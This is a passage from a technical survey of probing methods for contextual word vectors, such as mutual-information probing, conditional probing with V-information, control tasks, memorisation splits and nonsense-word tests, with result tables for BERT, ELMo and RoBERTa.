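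Total uncertainty is a sensible denominator for measuring how much of a label the word determines, but a poor one for judging BERT, because the word alone accounts for most of that uncertainty. Even a model that resolved every remaining ambiguity in English tags would gain at most 11% on this measure.

English is also the most favourable case for BERT. On dependency labels, BERT removes 47% of the uncertainty that remains with fastText in Korean, but only 14% in Finnish, 5% in Tamil and 4% in Turkish. It is hard to say how much of this variation comes from the languages and how much from probes that failed to extract the information in BERT's vectors.

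### What a perfect probe would measure

The uniqueness assumption has a second, stranger consequence. If every contextual vector is unique, there is a function that recovers the whole sentence from the vector, as well as the word. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so it cannot add information about the label, and because the sentence is recoverable, it cannot have lost any. With S for the sentence and perfect probes, the gain over the word type becomes

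I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W)

The vector R no longer appears, leaving the information that a sentence adds about a label once the word is known. This quantity depends on the language and the annotation scheme. BERT with random weights would have the same true gain as trained BERT if its vectors were also unique. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the representation, and that looking for syntax in contextual vectors is nonsensical under their definition.

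For GPT-style models, which read only from left to right, the true gain is what the preceding text adds.

Nikolaou and colleagues later proved uniqueness for left-to-right transformers and built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs the exact input text from a model's internal vectors in time linear in the text's length. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats the difficulty of this problem as one of computing the answer efficiently, since uniqueness already guarantees that there is only one. Recovering the word is much harder for a probe, which has to learn how to do it from a limited set of labelled tokens (fewer than 3,000 for Marathi).

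Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because in terms of information there is no difference. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction by writing the probe's cross-entropy as

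H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A low cross-entropy requires both an informative vector (high I) and a probe that has learned the task well (low KL), because it is the sum of the true remaining uncertainty, H(T) − I(T; R), and KL, neither of which can be negative. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that either one alone could produce it, which isn't quite right. BERT's 0.23 bits on English tags therefore guarantees that its vectors contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag, whatever the probe did. A difference between two cross-entropies can come from either term, however, as in the six negative gains. Zhu and Rudzicz also derive nearly identical errors for control functions and for Hewitt and Liang's random-label control tasks, so switching from one to the other would not avoid the problem.

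### Ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues concede that probing can also be understood as a test of how easily information can be extracted. A sentence and its BERT vectors may contain the same information, but BERT may make it easier to extract, which would be a fact about BERT. They do not try to measure this. One obstacle is that the number of layers in a probe is a bad measure of difficulty, since a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any function if that layer is wide enough. They note that ease of extraction lacks a formal definition, with the possible exception of V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes can extract. Hewitt and colleagues based their 2021 reply on V-information.

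They also concluded that part-of-speech labelling may not be a good task for studying the syntax in contextual vectors. A follow-up paper, *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), went further and called both tagging and dependency labelling "toy" tasks. It tested the most-frequent-tag baseline and a version for dependency labels, which stores the most frequent label of each pair of words. If a pair has no stored label, the baseline uses the most frequent label of the dependent word, then that of the head, and finally the most common label overall. The tag baseline got 86% of English tags right. The dependency baseline got 68% of labels right in English and between 58% and 67% in Basque, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish.

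In the follow-up, when Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues restricted linear probes severely enough, one-hot codes gave the best accuracy. A very simple probe can do little except use the word's identity, which a one-hot code provides in the most accessible form. On tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity under one of their measures.

To solve this, they proposed a harder task, full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find each word's head among all the words in the sentence. They used a standard parser without its recurrent layer, so the probe could get context only from the vectors. To compare representations, they plotted the best accuracy probes reached at each level of complexity and took the area under this curve (the Pareto hypervolume); a larger area is better. They measured complexity by how well a probe could memorise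 shuffled labels.

| Language | Tags, fastText | Tags, BERT | Labels, fastText | Labels, BERT | Parsing, fastText | Parsing, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Basque | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Turkish | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

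BERT's lead over fastText grows from nothing on tags to 0.13 on parsing in Finnish, and from 0.04 to 0.17 in English. This fits Hewitt and Manning's finding that vectors for isolated words are very poor at locating the links in a sentence. Marathi is the exception, where fastText stays slightly ahead even on parsing, perhaps because its treebank of about 3,000 tokens is too small to train a parser on.

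Pimentel and Cotterell later withdrew part of this argument. They wrote that the 2020 analysis described only the limit of unlimited data, where pre-trained vectors have no purpose because a probe could learn everything from the sentences themselves. Their replacement, Bayesian mutual information, depends on the N labelled examples d_N that the probe has seen:

I(R → T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N)

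Both terms are cross-entropies of a learner that has seen only those examples. The quantity is zero before any data and, under certain conditions, approaches the true mutual information as the data grows. It does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing a sentence with BERT can make it more informative to the learner. It can also be negative, when a vector misleads the learner.

They plotted this quantity for tags and dependency labels in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish, using training sets that ranged from a single example to the whole treebank. With very little English data, BERT and two related models gave negative information about dependency labels because the probe overfitted to their long vectors, while fastText still gave positive information. On tags, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText in Basque, Marathi and Turkish.

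Since part-of-speech tagging turned out to be hard for a probe with few examples, Pimentel and Cotterell concluded that harder tasks are necessary only if the measure of complexity is too crude. Tagging can therefore still distinguish between representations by how quickly a probe learns from them. Once there is plenty of data, though, the ambiguity of the words still limits how much context can contribute to the tags.

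## Adding the baseline to the probe instead of subtracting it, 2021

Pimentel and colleagues' negative gains suggest that real probes often recover the word poorly from a contextual vector. In that case, subtracting a word-level baseline lowers the vector's score for missing information that the word would have supplied. In 2021, Hewitt and colleagues proposed giving the baseline to both probes, so that the contextual vector only has to supply what the word does not.

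### The gap between ELMo's two layers

The 2021 study was meant to settle a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open. Linear probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, perhaps only because the word is easier to identify from the first. Hewitt and Liang supported this explanation with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on random tags. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for linear probes. Proj0 is ELMo's layer zero passed through an untrained recurrent layer.

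| Vectors | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than the first layer's because accuracy fell by 6.0 points on the random tags and by only 0.6 points on the real tags. A layer could therefore become more selective by losing information about the word, without representing grammar any better.

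ELMo's second layer barely beats Proj0, an untrained network, in accuracy (96.6% against 96.3%), and with a one-hidden-layer probe it scores slightly lower (97.0% against 97.1%). Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on Proj0 relies on word identity and that the probe on the second layer must use something else. Their inference is reasonable, but the second-layer probe still gets 65% of random tags right, so it has plenty of access to the word.

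Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, also found that word identity is harder to recover from deeper layers. They compressed each vector to the fewest dimensions that kept a probe within five points of its best accuracy. On random tags, their probes reached 95% at ELMo's layer zero, 88% at the first contextual layer and 82% at the second. On real tags, they reached 92%, 93% and 93% at the same layers. For BERT-base, accuracy on random tags fell from 80% at the fourth layer to 68% at the twelfth.

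### How subtraction can mislead

In an invented set of 100 tokens, 80 belong to words with only one possible tag, 50 of them nouns and 30 verbs. The other 20 are occurrences of the ambiguous word "flour", which is a noun 12 times and a verb 8 times. The contextual vector in this example records the correct tag for each occurrence of "flour" and is blank for every other word.

| Tokens | Number | Right from the word | Right from the vector | Right from both |
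|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous nouns | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unambiguous verbs | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| "flour" as a noun | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| "flour" as a verb | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 92 | 70 | 100 |

A probe on the word alone always labels "flour" a noun and gets 92 tokens right. A probe on the vector tags "flour" perfectly, but for the blank vectors it does best by predicting noun, so it misses all 30 unambiguous verbs and gets 70 right. Subtracting the baseline gives 70 − 92 = −22 points. From this number alone, a researcher would correctly conclude that the vector contains less information about parts of speech than the word does, but might wrongly conclude that it adds nothing. A probe that receives both gets all 100 right, 8 more than the word alone, because the vector contains exactly the information that the word lacks.

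The −22 is the 8 tokens that the vector resolves minus the 30 for which it has lost information. Real layers can have the same problem to a lesser degree.

The example violates Pimentel and colleagues' assumption that every contextual vector is unique, because all the blank vectors are identical. In real models the vectors are almost certainly unique, but if a small probe cannot recover the word from them, the effect is much the same as if they were not unique.

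### The procedure

Let B be the baseline vector for a token, usually layer zero, and φ(X) its contextual vector from the layer under study. Subtraction, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing, computes

baselined performance = Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

where Perf is a probe's score on held-out data. Conditional probing works as follows.

1. Join the two vectors end to end to make [B; φ(X)], which is twice as long as either, and train a probe on it.
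2. Join B to a vector of zeros to make [B; 0], and train a second probe of the same kind.
3. Score both probes on the same held-out data and subtract the second score from the first:

conditional performance = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros only fill the space where φ(X) would go. Any constant would do, and so would a probe on B alone. Leaving out differences between those last two options, the two measures are related by

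conditional − baselined = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf(φ(X))

The right-hand side is how much the word adds to a probe that already has the contextual vector. In the invented example it is 30 points, one for each verb that the vector has lost. The two methods agree if the layer has kept everything in the baseline that the probe can use, so comparing them also measures how much of that information each layer has lost.

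### Information that a probe can use

Hewitt and colleagues based their method on V-information, which Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2020. Shannon's mutual information was unsuitable because it ignores how hard information is to extract, so it cannot distinguish a model's vectors from the raw sentence. Suppose that a function assigns each possible sentence its own serial number. The number identifies the sentence, so it has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's vector for that sentence does, yet nobody could train a linear probe to read parts of speech from serial numbers.

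V-information adds such a limit. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The V-entropy of a label Y given a vector R is the lowest average loss that any probe f in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[r](y)]

Here f[r](y) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label y when it receives the vector r. The V-information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with having no vector at all:

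I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, these quantities equal Shannon's. With a smaller family, a computation can create V-information by rearranging information already in its input, so the data-processing inequality does not hold. Decrypting a message does this for a linear probe, and so does BERT when it turns a sentence into vectors from which the grammar is easier to read.

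When researchers score probes by cross-entropy, baselined probing estimates I_V(φ(X) → Y) − I_V(B → Y), and conditional probing estimates

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

In the invented example, the word leaves 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the tag, the vector leaves 0.76, and the two together leave none. Subtracting the word baseline therefore gives −0.57 bits, while conditioning on the word gives +0.19.

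Xu and colleagues had defined V-information for a single input, so Hewitt and colleagues had to extend it to several. They mainly require that, for any given input, the family contains a probe that ignores it. A linear probe can do this by setting the weights for that input to zero. A network whose first layer is random and frozen cannot, because that layer mixes the inputs. When the requirement holds, an extra input never raises the V-entropy, so conditional V-information is never negative and never lower than the baselined value.

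Pimentel and colleagues wanted the most accurate probe. Hewitt and colleagues instead treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, and they deliberately do not say which family is correct. Their measure does not account for how many examples a probe needs to learn the task. Minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, does so by counting the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers could add a baseline to that method in the same way.

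### ELMo and RoBERTa with the word supplied

The experiments used English text from the OntoNotes corpus for four tasks that label words: coarse part-of-speech tags (17 labels), fine-grained tags, dependency labels and named entities. A fifth task was to classify sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. All the probes were affine (linear plus a constant). For sentiment, the probe received the average of the sentence's word vectors.

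For dependency labels, the probe received only the word's own vector, whereas edge probing also provides the head's. The word itself is therefore much less predictive of the label, and the probe on RoBERTa's layer zero labeled only 66.9% of words correctly.

The table gives the results for ELMo in bits of V-information beyond layer zero.

| Task | Layer 1, subtracted | Layer 2, subtracted | Layer 1, conditioned | Layer 2, conditioned |
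|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine-grained tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Once both probes are given the word, the first layer's lead falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02 on coarse tags and from 0.04 to 0.01 on fine-grained tags. So Hewitt and Liang were at least partly right that the second layer looked worse because the word was harder to read from it, though the first layer still has slightly more information of its own about tags. On dependency labels, the lead only shrinks from 0.18 bits to 0.13, so word identity explains little of it. This agrees with Hewitt and Liang's own results, in which a probe that had to find each word's head reached 89.7% from the first layer and 84.5% from the second, with almost equal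 selectivity (6.7 and 6.2).

RoBERTa has twelve contextual layers, so it is a better test of what happens with depth. The next table shows four of them, again in bits beyond layer zero. Each figure is the uncertainty remaining with a probe on layer zero alone minus the uncertainty remaining with the probe for the listed layer, using the values Hewitt and colleagues report.

| Layer | Coarse tags, subtracted | Coarse tags, conditioned | Dependency labels, subtracted | Dependency labels, conditioned | Entities, subtracted | Entities, conditioned | Sentiment, subtracted | Sentiment, conditioned |
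|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.195 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.175 | 0.181 | −0.002 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.227 | 0.841 | 0.875 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.228 | 0.835 | 0.870 | 0.223 | 0.220 | 0.176 | 0.181 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.220 | 0.722 | 0.786 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.060 | 0.080 |

With subtraction, information about coarse tags peaks at the fourth layer and falls by a fifth by the last. With conditioning, it stays almost level, varying by only 0.003 bits between the third and eleventh layers. The upper layers therefore lose mostly information that the word already provides. The gap between the two columns is the amount that layer zero adds to a probe on the vector of the layer being probed. It rises from 0.008 bits at the fourth layer to 0.045 at the last, which fits the decline in word identity that Hernandez and Andreas measured in BERT.

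On dependency labels, conditioning reduces the drop between the fourth layer and the last from 0.119 bits to 0.089, so most of the drop remains. For entities and sentiment, the two methods give nearly the same curve. Layer zero is useful for these tasks, since a probe on it classifies sentiment with 80.8% accuracy, against 87.7% at the best layer. A plausible explanation for the similar curves is that the upper layers keep layer zero's information about sentiment and entities in a form the probe can read, so supplying it again changes little.

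Conditioning has much less effect on the estimate of how much context contributes overall. A probe on layer zero tags 90.8% of words correctly. Context adds at most 6.8 points when the probe receives only a contextual layer and 6.9 when it also receives layer zero. On dependency labels, the best gains are 19.8 and 20.5 points. Subtracting the baseline from the best layer's accuracy therefore gives almost the same estimate of how much a probe's accuracy depends on the sentence. Conditioning matters more for comparing layers, though the last layer's disadvantage on coarse tags was only 0.7 points without conditioning.

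### What counts as new information

The conditional gain can come from the word itself rather than the sentence. V-information increases when a layer makes information easier for the probe to extract, including information about the word alone. RoBERTa splits many words into pieces, and Hewitt and colleagues averaged the vectors of a word's pieces. A linear probe may be unable to work out the tag of "glumly" from the average of two layer-zero vectors, whereas the first layer can combine the pieces before the probe receives them. The resulting gain would look like an effect of context even though the neighbouring words had no part in it. Running each word through the model by itself would give a stricter baseline, but the experiments conditioned only on layer zero.

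The gain also depends on whether the probe can combine its two inputs. An affine probe gives each label a score that is the sum of one part from the word and one part from the context. For tagging, this is often a good way to combine them. Suppose that the word w and the context c are independent of each other once the tag t is known. Then

log p(t | w, c) = log p(t | w) + log p(c | t) + constant

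where the constant is the same for every tag. The sum is exactly what an affine probe can compute, provided that the vectors encode the two terms in a linear form. The word "flour" makes noun likely and verb possible, a preceding "you" favours verb, and the probe adds the two.

Other labels depend on the combination. In "the thunder frightened the dog", the subject causes the fear and the object feels it, but in "the dog feared the thunder", these roles are reversed. Suppose a probe has to decide whether a noun names the cause of the fear or the one who feels it. Suppose the baseline identifies the verb, the contextual vector records only whether the noun is a subject or an object, and all four combinations of verb and grammatical role are equally common.

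| Verb | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| frighten | cause | the one who is afraid |
| fear | the one who is afraid | cause |

Neither input alone gives any information about the label, so each leaves one bit of uncertainty and subtraction gives a gain of zero. Conditional probing also gives zero with an affine probe, because being a subject would have to raise the score for "cause" with one verb and lower it with the other. Such a probe does best by giving both labels a probability of one half. A probe with a hidden layer can learn all four cases, and conditional probing then attributes the full bit to the contextual vector.

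The same vectors therefore have a gain of zero or one bit, depending on V. When the gain is one bit, it is also debatable whether to attribute that bit to the contextual vector or to the verb. A researcher who conditioned on the contextual vector and then added the verb would attribute the whole bit to the verb. The gains for the baseline and the representation would then add up to two bits, although the label contains only one.

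This matters less for part-of-speech tags than for semantic roles, which Hewitt and colleagues did not test. It could matter somewhat for dependency labels, where their affine probes may have understated what the upper layers add.

### Longer inputs and small differences

The probe on [B; φ(X)] has twice as many inputs as an ordinary probe. With 17 tags and RoBERTa's 768-number vectors, it has about 26,000 weights instead of 13,000. Padding the baseline probe's input with zeros gives the two probes nominally the same number of weights, but the weights that multiply zeros cannot help the baseline probe fit its training data or overfit it.

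Kunz and Kuhlmann's 2020 experiment with doubled ELMo vectors showed that vector length alone can change a probe's accuracy when training data is scarce. Hewitt and colleagues ran a similar check by joining RoBERTa's layer zero to itself. The remaining uncertainty fell from 0.336 bits to 0.335 on coarse tags, from 1.468 to 1.466 on dependency labels and from 0.643 to 0.639 on sentiment, and did not change on entities. Length is therefore not a serious problem with this much data, though it could be on a treebank as small as Pimentel and colleagues' Marathi one.

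The same check gives a rough estimate of the noise, since a copy of the baseline contains no new information. Differences of a few thousandths of a bit are within the noise. Entity F1 is noisier, and rose from 53.5 to 54.3 when the probe received the copy.

In theory, adding layer zero should never make a probe worse, but it did in a few cases, probably because of noise. It raised the remaining uncertainty from 0.545 bits to 0.549 on sentiment at RoBERTa's fourth layer, and from 0.168 to 0.171 on entities at its eighth. In ELMo, the first layer's gain on sentiment fell from 0.18 to 0.17. Training only approximates the best probe in the family, so conditional estimates have the same problem that gave Pimentel and colleagues negative gains, though the errors in these experiments are much smaller.

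### Conditioning on the previous layer

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, changed the baseline from layer zero to the layer immediately below. Layer i is then responsible only for what it adds to layer i − 1:

local conditional gain = Acc([l_i; l_{i−1}]) − Acc(l_{i−1})

The study probed seven BERT models, each trained on a different language, using 1,000 sentences per language and a probe with one small hidden layer. Two tasks were to predict a token's tag, one on tokens that carry their word's most frequent tag and one on the remaining tokens. The other two were to find the position of a word's head and of its head's head. The table shows which layer scored highest on average under each of four ways of using a baseline.

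| Task | Layer zero, subtracted | Layer zero, conditioned | Previous layer, subtracted | Previous layer, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tags | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Other tags | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Head | 6.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Head's head | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Conditioning on layer zero moves the peak deeper in every row, as it did in RoBERTa. The shift is largest for the most frequent tags, which are the ones layer zero can supply.

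Kunz and Kuhlmann found that words used with an unusual tag do not account for the deeper peak, even though only context can identify those tags. In four of the seven models, the conditioned score peaked at an earlier layer for unusual tags than for usual ones. In English the peaks were at layers 8 and 10, respectively, and the score for unusual tags fell more steeply in the upper layers. However, the position of a peak is weak evidence when the curve is as flat as RoBERTa's, because a tiny change in accuracy can move the peak by several layers.

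When each layer is compared with the one before it, the largest gains come in the earliest layers. On average, the first three layers account for about 76% of the total gain in accuracy on both groups of tags, 67% on heads and 61% on heads of heads. (The totals leave out layers where accuracy fell.) Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most useful features for these tasks are surprisingly shallow, since most of the improvement comes as soon as the model can combine neighbouring words. This agrees with the results of Tenney and colleagues' window baselines.

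The first layer's share of the gain on the most frequent tags ranged from zero in the German and Turkish models to 44% in the Finnish model. The seven models differ in training data as well as language, so the cause of the variation is unclear.

Kunz and Kuhlmann got similar results whether they subtracted the previous layer or conditioned on it. The layers' shares of the gain differed between the two methods by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 11 to 17 between the two tasks of a pair. They prefer conditioning on theoretical grounds but consider the simpler subtraction justifiable here. A single transformer layer probably discards little of what the one below it contained, so conditioning has little to restore. The losses add up over twelve layers, so the choice matters more when the baseline is layer zero.

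### The design outside part-of-speech tagging

Researchers have also used the add-and-compare design on properties unrelated to word classes. *How High Is 0.6?* applied both methods to Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The probes predicted the state of each square from the model's vectors. The baseline recorded which player had placed each disc but did not apply the rule by which discs change colour. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

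| Labels for a square | Baseline | Model's vector | Both | Subtracted | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 76.8 | 74.5 | 76.7 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 80.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 17.8 | 18.0 |

For the first set of labels, subtraction makes the vector look worse than the baseline, and conditioning corrects this by showing that the vector adds nothing to the baseline. For the second set, the vector contains nearly all the information in the baseline, and the two methods agree. Both methods support the same conclusion here, that a linear probe can read the effect of the colour changes only when the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is.

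The roles can also be reversed. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used the probe on a model's hidden vectors as the baseline and added the probability that the model assigned to the string, adjusted for length. This brought no consistent improvement across models or datasets. A separate regression could recover the probability from the hidden vectors fairly well, which may be why adding it did not help.

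### How much there was to gain

Conditional probing measures what a vector adds without saying how much it could have added. *How High Is 0.6?* illustrates the difference with small transformers that combine the results of simulated scientific studies, a task that requires estimating how much the studies truly differ from one another. The target is a number rather than a label, so the score is R², the share of the target's variance that a probe explains. For a probe that predicts the number by minimising squared error, the conditional V-information becomes a difference in R², multiplied by the target's variance:

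I_V(φ(X) → T | B) = Var(T) · (R² from both − R² from B)

When the test data became noisier, the conditional gain for this quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The best gain a linear probe could get from the full input also fell, from 0.66 to 0.36, so the model's vectors captured 97% of the available gain before the change and 95% after it. The data had become less informative and the representation had hardly changed, but the conditional gain alone would suggest that the vectors had become half as informative.

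The same calculation makes the RoBERTa results comparable across tasks. A probe on layer zero leaves 0.336 bits of uncertainty about coarse tags, which is the most that any contextual vector could add. The best conditioned gain is 0.228 bits, or 68% of that maximum. For dependency labels, the best gain is 0.875 of a possible 1.468 bits, or 60%.

| Task | Uncertainty left by layer zero (bits) | Best conditioned gain (bits) | Share removed |
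|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.336 | 0.228 | 68% |
| Dependency labels | 1.468 | 0.875 | 60% |
| Named entities | 0.391 | 0.228 | 58% |
| Sentiment | 0.643 | 0.192 | 30% |

As with relative error reduction, the true shares are somewhat higher, because even a perfect probe would leave some uncertainty. Context adds nearly four times as many bits on dependency labels as on tags, mostly because knowing the word still leaves more than four times as much uncertainty about the labels.

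## Testing on words that do not give the label away, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups changed the test data so that a probe could not score well by memorizing each word's label. Lexical baselines and conditional probing instead change the vectors that the probe receives.

Testing on new words rules out memorisation, but a probe on layer zero can still generalise from one word to others with similar vectors, so some of its accuracy may come from the word itself.

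### Seen and unseen words

With static embeddings, a researcher can train the probe on half of the vocabulary and test it on the other half. Contextual vectors come from whole sentences, and any two large sets of sentences share many words. Scoring only the test words that never occur in the training data doesn't solve the problem, because those words are mostly rare, and a lower score on them than on the other words might reflect only their rarity.

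Rosa and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, proposed a way to make the two groups comparable.

1. Split the annotated training sentences at random into two halves and train the probe on one of them.
2. Call a word "seen" if it occurs in that half but not in the other, and "unseen" if it occurs only in the other half.
3. Score the test tokens of seen and unseen words separately, and ignore all other tokens.

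A word that occurs in n training sentences is equally likely to be seen or unseen, with a probability of about (1/2)ⁿ for each. The two groups should therefore contain the same mix of common and rare words, so any difference in accuracy between them measures memorisation.

They tested the method on a transformer that translates Czech into English, probing for part of speech at layer zero and at the encoder's output. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten random splits.

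| Probe | Training sentences | Layer zero, seen | Layer zero, unseen | Encoder output, seen | Encoder output, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 | 98.5 | 74.3 | 90.5 | 87.3 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 97.0 | 82.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Linear | 30,000 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| One hidden layer | 50 | 98.5 | 76.6 | 97.7 | 93.3 |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 | 97.7 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 94.9 |
| One hidden layer | 30,000 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 97.7 | 96.1 |

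At layer zero, memorisation adds 24 points with 50 training sentences and 4 to 5 points with 30,000. On the encoder's output, it never adds more than 4.4 points, and the gain disappears for the linear probe trained on the most data.

Comparing the encoder's output with layer zero gives different results for words the probe saw in training and words it did not. With the larger probe, layer zero beats the encoder's output on seen words at every training size, so subtracting its accuracy would make the measured gain from context negative. On unseen words, the encoder's output leads by 16.7 points with 50 sentences and by 1.9 with 30,000. Part of the lexical baseline's accuracy therefore comes from the probe memorising its labelled data. But a probe on layer zero still tags 94.2% of unseen words correctly, so most of what the word contributes does not depend on memorisation.

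Pimentel and colleagues objected to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure, which counts memorised labels against a probe, arguing that memorisation is part of knowing a language. Someone who learns the word "president", for example, learns that it is a noun. This objection is stronger when the question is how much of a test score comes from the word, since a remembered label is part of that share. It is weaker when the question is what the model's vectors contain, because the probe would remember the labels of random vectors just as well.

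The method covers only part of the vocabulary. A word that occurs in ten training sentences is unseen in about one in a thousand splits, and "the" is never unseen. Rosa and colleagues accept the absence of very common words, which they expect a network to treat as special cases anyway, but consider the lack of ordinary nouns and verbs a shortcoming. Common words make up most of any text, so the method provides little information about most of the tokens that a normal probing score is based on.

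The rows of the table also describe different sets of words. With 50 sentences the two groups include some fairly common words, but with 30,000 nearly all are rare. The translation system's vocabulary had only 25,000 words. If it used one shared vector for all others, the probe could not have memorised those words individually at layer zero, which may partly explain why the gap shrinks.

Bisazza and Tump had earlier split the vocabulary at random, training a probe on tokens of the words in one half and testing it on tokens of the words in the other. The test then includes common words, but Rosa and colleagues point out that a training token's contextual vector may contain information about neighbouring words that are supposed to be unseen.

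### Invented words

The words that the probe had not seen in Rosa and colleagues' test had usually appeared many times in the language model's own training data. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used nonsense words that were unlikely to have appeared in the training data of either the probe or the model. They named their sentences after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", in which a reader can tell that "toves" is a plural noun and "gyre" a verb without knowing what either means.

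They took a list of one-syllable English pseudowords that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility and added regular endings by rule, which gave 1,361 word types. In the test set of an English treebank, they then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random pseudowords of the same grammatical form, where one was available. The new sentences kept the original function words, word order and dependency trees.

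They trained two probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on the same 1,398 sentences with and without the replacements. Both probes are meant to recover the dependency tree. They scored the first, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, by the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances for all pairs of words. The second, the perceptron probe, is trained to produce distances whose minimum spanning tree matches the annotated tree, and they scored it by the share of correct links. They probed the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

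Two of their baselines ignore the words, so they score the same on both test sets. One links each word to the next, and the other predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. They also trained probes on layer zero and on fastText vectors joined to BERT's position vectors.

Every model did worse on the invented words. With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 percentage points, but all stayed ahead of the baselines, and BERT still led the fastText baseline by 20.4 points. Results were worse with the structural probe. BERT's lead over the most-common-tree baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the chain that links each word to the next (0.584).

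Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that probes trained on ordinary text partly use meaning to find syntax, and that the probes' scores should not be used to support claims that BERT encodes syntax. The conclusion about the probes seems sound. Knowing what chefs and soups are helps to find the syntactic links in "the chef cooked the soup", and a probe that learned to rely on such knowledge would be less accurate on sentences where word meanings gave no clues.

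The size of the drop is harder to interpret because, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge, it may reflect a weakness of the probes rather than the models. A fair test would also train the probe on invented words, but the two researchers did not have enough of these words. BERT may represent the structure of a Jabberwocky sentence in a slightly different part of its vector that a probe trained on ordinary sentences does not use.

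Word splitting may add to the drop. When a model split a word into pieces, the probe received only the first piece's vector. Invented words probably split more often than real ones, and the ending that marks a plural or a verb form may then fall in a later piece. BERT and RoBERTa can pass that information back to the first piece, but GPT-2 cannot because it processes text from left to right. Probing only the first piece could therefore explain some of GPT-2's poor result.

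The test measures how well probes find links between words, so it gives no direct figure for part-of-speech tags or dependency labels. The results suggest that BERT keeps much of its advantage over word-level vectors when the content words are unknown, at least with the perceptron probe. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that links without labels or directions are a limited version of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, some much more common than others, but about a billion when the trees include a root and the 36 relation labels.

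### One word, several senses

The same word can also take different labels in different contexts. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) used words in English Wikipedia annotated with 34 semantic classes, such as food, organisation and person. "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy".

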